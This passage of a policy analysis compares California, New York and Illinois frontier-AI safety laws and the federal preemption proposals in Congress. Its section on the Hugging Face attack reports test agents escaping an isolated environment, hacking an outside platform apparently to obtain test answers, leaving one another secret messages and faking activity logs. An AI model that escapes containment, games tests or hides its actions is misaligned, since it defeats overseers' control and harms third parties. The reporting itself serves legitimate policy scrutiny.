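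SB 53 didn't resolve the objection in Newsom's veto message, because it also covers only models above a computing threshold. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in what companies have to do.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (100 trillion trillion). Computing used to fine-tune the model later counts toward the total. The California Legislature put two sets of duties in the law. Every frontier developer must:

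- publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them
- report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk
- not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

"Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also:

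- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it
- summarize their risk assessments in the report on each new model
- send the emergency office regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards, rather than setting a safety standard that every framework has to meet. The state can then hold the developer to those choices. The developer can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

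SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has duties under the law but faces no fine for breaking them.

### How New York and Illinois adapted it

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That version differed from the final law. For example, it covered models that exceeded both the 10^26 threshold and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

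Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended version replaced much of the text with language from California's law. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry and reduced what developers have to do. Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026.

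Some of the copying is nearly word for word. The New York State Senate's text includes the statement that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". SB 53 contains the same sentence, except that it joins the two halves with "but" instead of "and".

New York kept some provisions of its own. It shortened the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk says an office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS) will administer the law with the attorney general. Large developers must file disclosure statements and pay fees to cover the office's costs, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

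Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. The law uses the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also bars local AI rules, as California and Texas do to different degrees. Its deadline and fines match New York's, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

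Illinois added yearly audits by an independent third party, an idea Newsom had rejected along with SB 1047. The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the materials it needs, according to DLA Piper (2026). The audits start in 2028, or 90 days after a company passes the revenue threshold, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
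|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue at which the heavier duties apply | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
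| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforced by | Attorney general | DFS and attorney general | Attorney general |
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Source | California Legislature; KQED | Davis Polk; BillTrack50 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Carahsoft |

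The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

### How many models pass the threshold

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says "only a handful" of models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, but cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With 2027 less than a month away, "a handful" is more likely to be out of date than the projection is to be too high, because leading developers now release several models a year and SB 53 counts the computing used in later training toward the total.

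There is no official count. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. New York's disclosure statements could produce a better list of companies from 2027, though not necessarily of models.

A developer needs only one framework however many models it releases, so the number of companies matters more than the number of models. But if 200 models pass the threshold by 2030, many smaller companies could come under the law. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on whether the definitions still fit the companies at the frontier.

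### The five conditions

SB 53 meets some of Bradford's five conditions for spread through the market much better than others.

California's market is so large that a developer that stopped serving the state would lose many consumers and business customers. New York and Illinois add to the pressure to comply. According to Crowell & Moring, any developer whose models are available to users in one of the three states has to follow that state's law.

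**California's regulatory capacity is limited.** The emergency office collects reports, but SB 53 doesn't give it the power to inspect companies. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that the state will have to rely on whistleblowers, press reports and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, is more positive about its design but also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. New York's fee-funded office and Illinois's auditors may do better, but neither state's law has taken effect.

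SB 53 is strict only compared with states that have no such law. Senator Scott Wiener's office described it as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law, so companies that had kept those commitments had little to change. Illinois's law is the strictest of the three because it requires audits.

A developer can't easily avoid SB 53 by training its model in Nevada, because its customers stay in California and the law's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where the training happens. Applying the law to a company with no customers in the state would raise the constitutional problem that the Supreme Court left open in *Ross*. New York avoided some of that risk by covering only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, according to IRMI, an insurance research company. But Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle"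 with open models, which people can download, because many of them, often from overseas, are already freely available.

Whether a company can split its compliance by state depends on the duty:

- **Published documents** can't be split, because people in Ohio can read them online too.
- **Incident reports** go to particular agencies. California's are exempt from its public records law, so Ohio gets nothing unless California passes a report on.
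- **Audits** check whether a company complies with Illinois's law. If an auditor finds a weakness in a procedure that the company uses for every customer, the fix could help people elsewhere, but no other state can require the audit to continue.
- **Fines** go only to the state that wins them. Ohio can't fine a developer for breaking an Illinois law.

Reporting deadlines may spread in a limited way. A developer that has to report an incident to New York within 72 hours will already have most of the information California requires, so it could send both reports at once, though it doesn't have to.

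### Evidence of spread so far

There is strong evidence that California's rules spread through legislation in other states. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, and Hochul said New York's law "builds on California's recently adopted framework". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois's law as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws.

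Copying sometimes made laws weaker. New York's legislators had already passed their own bill, but California's text replaced much of it with lighter duties. Illinois then adopted the framework and threshold that the California and New York laws shared, used New York's deadline and added audits. Privacy law spread in a similar way. Companies want similar rules across states, and they can ask other states to adopt a text that one large state has already accepted.

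Other states have done less, and most have no frontier AI law. Virginia passed SB 384, but according to DLA Piper it only tells officials to study whether a system of independent AI auditors would work.

De facto spread is harder to prove, because the main developers published safety frameworks before they had to. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice, though not all developers followed it consistently. A framework on a company's website today is therefore weak evidence of the law's effect. Better evidence would be a safeguard that a company added because of SB 53 and then used for customers everywhere.

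KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 can require a large developer to publish such a change but can't prevent it.

Compliance with the duty to publish is also in dispute. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The accusation is not a legal finding, but if it is correct, OpenAI may have broken SB 53 in two ways, because the law requires large developers to summarize their assessments and to follow their own frameworks.

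### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but AI agents running on them found a flaw in an internal service that downloads software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to the testing.

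California's emergency office decided that the attack did not have to be reported under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told legislators on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Under SB 53 an incident is critical if it involves one of the following:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this causes death or injury.
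2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack fell far short of a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it. Nobody died or was injured, and the intruders reached only five customer datasets.

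It is less clear whether the attack fell under the rule on deceptive models. The rule exempts evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED treats the attack as exempt. But OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. California could have argued that this was deception outside the exemption, but it would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

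New York and Illinois use similar definitions, so their laws probably wouldn't have required the company to report the attack either. The 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that companies must report.

Wiener says SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Its yearly audits might have found the weak test environment beforehand, although a yearly audit can miss a flaw in a system that engineers change every week. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, doubted the existing law's effect more broadly. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said at the August hearing.

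After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company may want its rivals to face stricter rules too, but it also had an obvious reason to repair its reputation.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. He had opened an investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the department is also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

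The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws but not SB 53.

| Law | What it forbids | How Bonta applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and monitoring |
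| Public nuisance law (section 3494 of the Civil Code) | Interference with rights that a community shares | OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on computers connected to the internet |

SB 53 leaves room for this approach because it preserves remedies under existing law. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under that law.

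Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that agents had escaped before the Hugging Face attack and that it broke its internal policies. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. The complaint describes OpenAI's replies as "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026).

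OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The independent investigators had access to OpenAI's records, but they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, and their review covered only 18 days.

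The size of the penalties depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once, the penalty would be about $200,000 per defendant, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each misled customer, the total could be far higher. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices.

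The suit could settle several questions that SB 53 leaves open. A court may have to decide whether a company's general safety promises can be deceptive when it breaks them in internal tests that customers never see, and whether risky testing can be a public nuisance before it causes widespread harm. The answers would matter to every developer with research operations in California, including those whose models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

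A win for Bonta could also have effects outside California, because he wants an order that makes OpenAI change its practices. OpenAI doesn't test its models separately for each state, so stronger isolation in its research environment would protect a company in Ohio as much as one in California. Such an order would be a clearer case of one state changing a product nationwide than anything SB 53 has produced so far. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the case has barely begun.

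### What the state laws don't reach

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government," so a developer doesn't have to count harm that a federal agency could lawfully cause by using its model in a cyber operation. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer could omit information from a report to the state if its contract forbids disclosing it. Even without these exceptions, intergovernmental immunity would stop California from regulating the agency itself.

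SB 53 also gives state officials no power to delay a release. A developer can publish its report on a new model the day the model launches. The federal government has exercised much more control over releases in 2026, even though Congress has not passed a licensing law for AI.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for frontier models. It left the head of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power makes a model a frontier model, according to Crowell & Moring. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes how the system has worked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026):

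1. The order invites developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement.
2. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.
3. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

A developer that can lose its best models for weeks has good reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" framework. In practice, the federal government can therefore hold up a product, as SB 1047's critics feared a state would. But the public learns much less about the federal framework than about compliance with SB 53. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

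All three states have planned for formal federal standards. California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. New York has a similar provision, and Illinois accepts compliance with "equivalent" federal standards, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. A private arrangement between officials and companies probably wouldn't qualify in California, because SB 53 requires a federal law, regulation or guidance document that sets standards for reporting incidents.

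### Frontier AI compared with cars and privacy

| | Frontier AI | Vehicle emissions | Consumer privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a state need federal permission? | No | California needs a waiver, and other states must copy its standards exactly | No |
| Cost of separate versions | High if the rule changes training, low for notices and safeguards that depend on location | Affordable, since carmakers could build a California version and a federal one | Usually low, because companies can check where a customer lives |
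| Companies covered | A small group of developers | Large vehicle manufacturers | Businesses in nearly every industry |
| Main enforcer | State attorneys general, and DFS in New York | State air agencies | State attorneys general, and the privacy agency in California |
| Federal rival | Informal control over releases, and no preempting statute | EPA and the Clean Air Act | Laws for particular industries, and no general statute |

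State AI laws benefit from covering only a few companies. An attorney general can watch a few developers more closely than thousands of websites, and the developers sell nearly the same models everywhere. But rules about training would be the most expensive to confine to one state, and none of the three laws tells developers how to train a model. The laws mostly require documents and reports.

A developer will soon have to comply with three frontier AI laws. Much of the work overlaps because the states share definitions and thresholds, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says New York's changes should make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states. But legislatures don't have to keep their laws similar, and Illinois has already departed from the other two states on audits.

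## Bills in Congress: freeze, ceiling or floor

Congress could address the differences among state AI laws by setting a ceiling or a floor, the same choice it faces on privacy. It could also freeze state laws, stopping states from enforcing them for a set number of years. Members of Congress have proposed all three since 2025. A few words in each proposal's preemption clause would determine which state laws survive.

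### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year freeze on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that the freeze would have preempted all state AI laws that weren't "generally applicable" and replaced them with "essentially nothing".

A generally applicable law covers people whether or not they use AI. Under the moratorium, Illinois could still have punished an employer for racial discrimination, even if software had made the decision. But it could not have enforced a rule written specifically for AI, such as one requiring employers to tell job applicants that they use it.

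In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Its opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

### The White House framework and the Blackburn draft

In recommendations published on March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would keep states from regulating how companies develop AI but let them keep their general laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

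Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had led the effort to remove the moratorium, also drafted a national framework that combined preemption with new protections for children and artists.

### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

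Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange. Bullock found that some of its transparency rules came almost word for word from SB 53, so California's text had spread to Congress as well as to New York and Illinois.

Trahan's staff sorted the affected state laws into three groups in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026):

- **Federalize:** the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general would help to enforce the federal version.
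- **Preempt:** California's AB 2013 on training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video.
- **Preserve:** laws on the use of AI after its release, and general laws on subjects such as civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy.

Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. Either way, the state would lose the power to enforce its own version.

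Bullock thinks the draft would also have preempted more than those lists suggest. No earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to work out what it means. It is narrower than the SECURE Data Act's "relates to" but broader than the federal spam email law's "expressly regulates", which covers only laws that name the subject.

Bullock expected courts to look at a law's effect rather than its label. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on the sale of certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses".

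By the same reasoning, a state could not save a law about training by writing it as a law about selling chatbots. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override Texas's HB 149 and Colorado's new AI law. It might also override child safety laws for chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9925, contains the preemption clause in section 9(b). It bars states and their cities from adopting or enforcing any rule that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on three subjects:

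- disclosing information about catastrophic risks
- outside audits of how a developer manages those risks
- reporting safety incidents to governments.

Section 9 also has savings clauses, which list the kinds of state law that the bill would leave in force:

- general laws that don't target AI developers
- rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI, as long as the rules put no duties on developers about building or releasing a model
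- laws that protect minors from harm by AI
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

Under this wording, AB 2013 would probably survive, because it requires a summary of training data for consumers and does not address catastrophes. San Francisco's ban on facial recognition by city departments would survive because it does not address catastrophes either. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

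In return for these limits on states, the bill would create stronger federal duties than any state now imposes. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Unlike SB 53, the bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have required a report on the Hugging Face attack.

Large developers would also need a yearly outside audit, and the very largest would need a federally licensed organization to assess their safety measures at least every six months. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Fines for breaking the transparency and audit rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who opt in could sue to collect them.

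### Problems with the wording of section 9

**The word "new" is ambiguous.** The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But California could argue that a duty it created in 2025 isn't new. A developer would reply that the clause bars states from enforcing laws as well as adopting them. "New" could also mean any duty that the federal act doesn't already impose, in which case a state could keep a law that matches the federal one.

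**The bill shields more companies from state law than it regulates.** Its duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the preemption clause covers anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. A state could not require a company just below the threshold to report a dangerous incident, and no federal rule would require it. The Commerce Department could widen this gap because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

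The last savings clause covers only state governments. A city that buys AI only from vendors that pass a safety audit might therefore have to defend that rule in court. City rules on privacy or police use of AI would be safe because they fall outside the three barred subjects.

Section 9 also has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years.

### Example: three state laws under each proposal

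Suppose a state passes three laws. The first requires frontier developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours. The second requires them to have a yearly outside audit. The third requires employers to tell job applicants when AI screens them.

| State law | 2025 moratorium (freeze) | June 2026 draft (freeze with federal rules) | FRONTIER Act (ceiling) | Trahan's November plan (floor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
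| Incident reports within 48 hours | Suspended for ten years | Suspended for three years | Barred | Survives, because the federal deadline is 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Suspended for ten years | Suspended for three years | Barred | Unclear, because the federal bill also requires a yearly audit |
| Notice of AI in hiring | Suspended for ten years | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |
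| Source | Bullock | Bullock; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan | U.S. House of Representatives | Broadband Breakfast |

These results are inferences from the wording, since no court has interpreted any of these proposals.

The hiring law would probably survive the June draft because it regulates employers that use AI, not companies that develop it. It would also survive the FRONTIER Act, even when applied to an employer that builds its own screening software. Such an employer counts as a developer, but telling applicants about AI has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

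### The move toward a floor

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. The groups asked for "a strong floor" that would let states add their own rules, and for safety standards set by the government rather than by the companies.

Trahan made a similar shift on November 19, when she published a new summary that called for "floor preemption". The federal bill would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more than it does, according to Broadband Breakfast.

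On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced another plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The plan is an outline with no preemption clause for a court to apply, so its effect on state laws will depend on the bill that follows.

### Who decides that a state law is more protective?

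Many state laws are hard to compare with the federal bill because they would be stricter in some ways and weaker in others. Illinois's audits will apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act's audits would start at $50 million, for developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The federal rule would cover more companies, but an Illinois auditor might look at things that a federal one doesn't.

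People can also disagree about what protects the public. The FRONTIER Act lets developers remove details from published audit reports to protect cybersecurity. If a state required the full report, both residents and hackers would learn more about a developer's failures.

Congress could give the decision to one of three bodies:

- **The Commerce Department** could approve or reject each state law. This would give quick answers, but the answers could change with each president, as they have for California's greenhouse gas standards.
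- **The courts** could decide when a developer sues. Judges are more independent of the president, but a case can take years, and different courts might reach different results.
- **The state** could decide for itself, subject to limited federal review, as California does under the Clean Air Act. Few state laws would fall, so developers would gain little uniformity.

Congress would also have to choose whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. If it compared single provisions, a developer might have to follow the federal rule on audits and a state's rule on incident reports. If it compared whole laws, a state could keep a weak provision if the rest of its law was strong.

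### The case for one national standard

Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). OpenAI also wants a national framework, and in June it proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). But one standard would save frontier developers only a modest amount today, because the three state laws have so much in common.

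Bullock makes the stronger argument that states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI well. A developer can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that reveals very little. Bullock's example is xAI, whose framework describes its safety practices only in general terms. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for frameworks and revoke lenient auditors' licenses.

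This is a good argument for a federal law but a weaker one for preemption, since the department could have the same powers under a floor. Bullock would accept preemption limited to the subjects Congress regulates, but thought the June draft would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad.

### The case for leaving states free

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn state safeguards into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call. He argued that state lawmakers had held technology companies to account while Congress stalled.

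Bullock adds that the biggest loss would be laws that states have not passed yet. As AI becomes more capable and its risks harder to deny, states will probably pass laws in the next few years that were not politically possible in 2026. If Congress barred those laws and did not update its own, the whole country could be stuck with the 2026 rules. Something similar has already happened with greenhouse gases from cars. The federal standards are gone, but states are still barred from setting their own.

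Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that states would give up little, because the federal duties are stronger than anything the states have now. The strictest state proposals have failed, and those that became law mostly match what the industry already does, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Commerce Department would also have to review its minimum requirements every year, so the federal standard could improve without a new act of Congress.

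That reply depends on how well the department does its job. Bullock noted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Under a ceiling, a state that thought the department was doing too little could sue developers for breaking the federal rules but couldn't write better rules itself.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day the sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face attack, new language on containing AI models. By late November the sponsors were rewriting the bill to protect stronger state laws.

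Like the SECURE Data Act, the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control the House, which will make a ceiling harder to pass there. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

A floor would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto it. In November 2025 Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, as Jung recounts, but a floor would let states keep different rules. The New York and Illinois frontier laws take effect on January 1, days before the new Congress begins.
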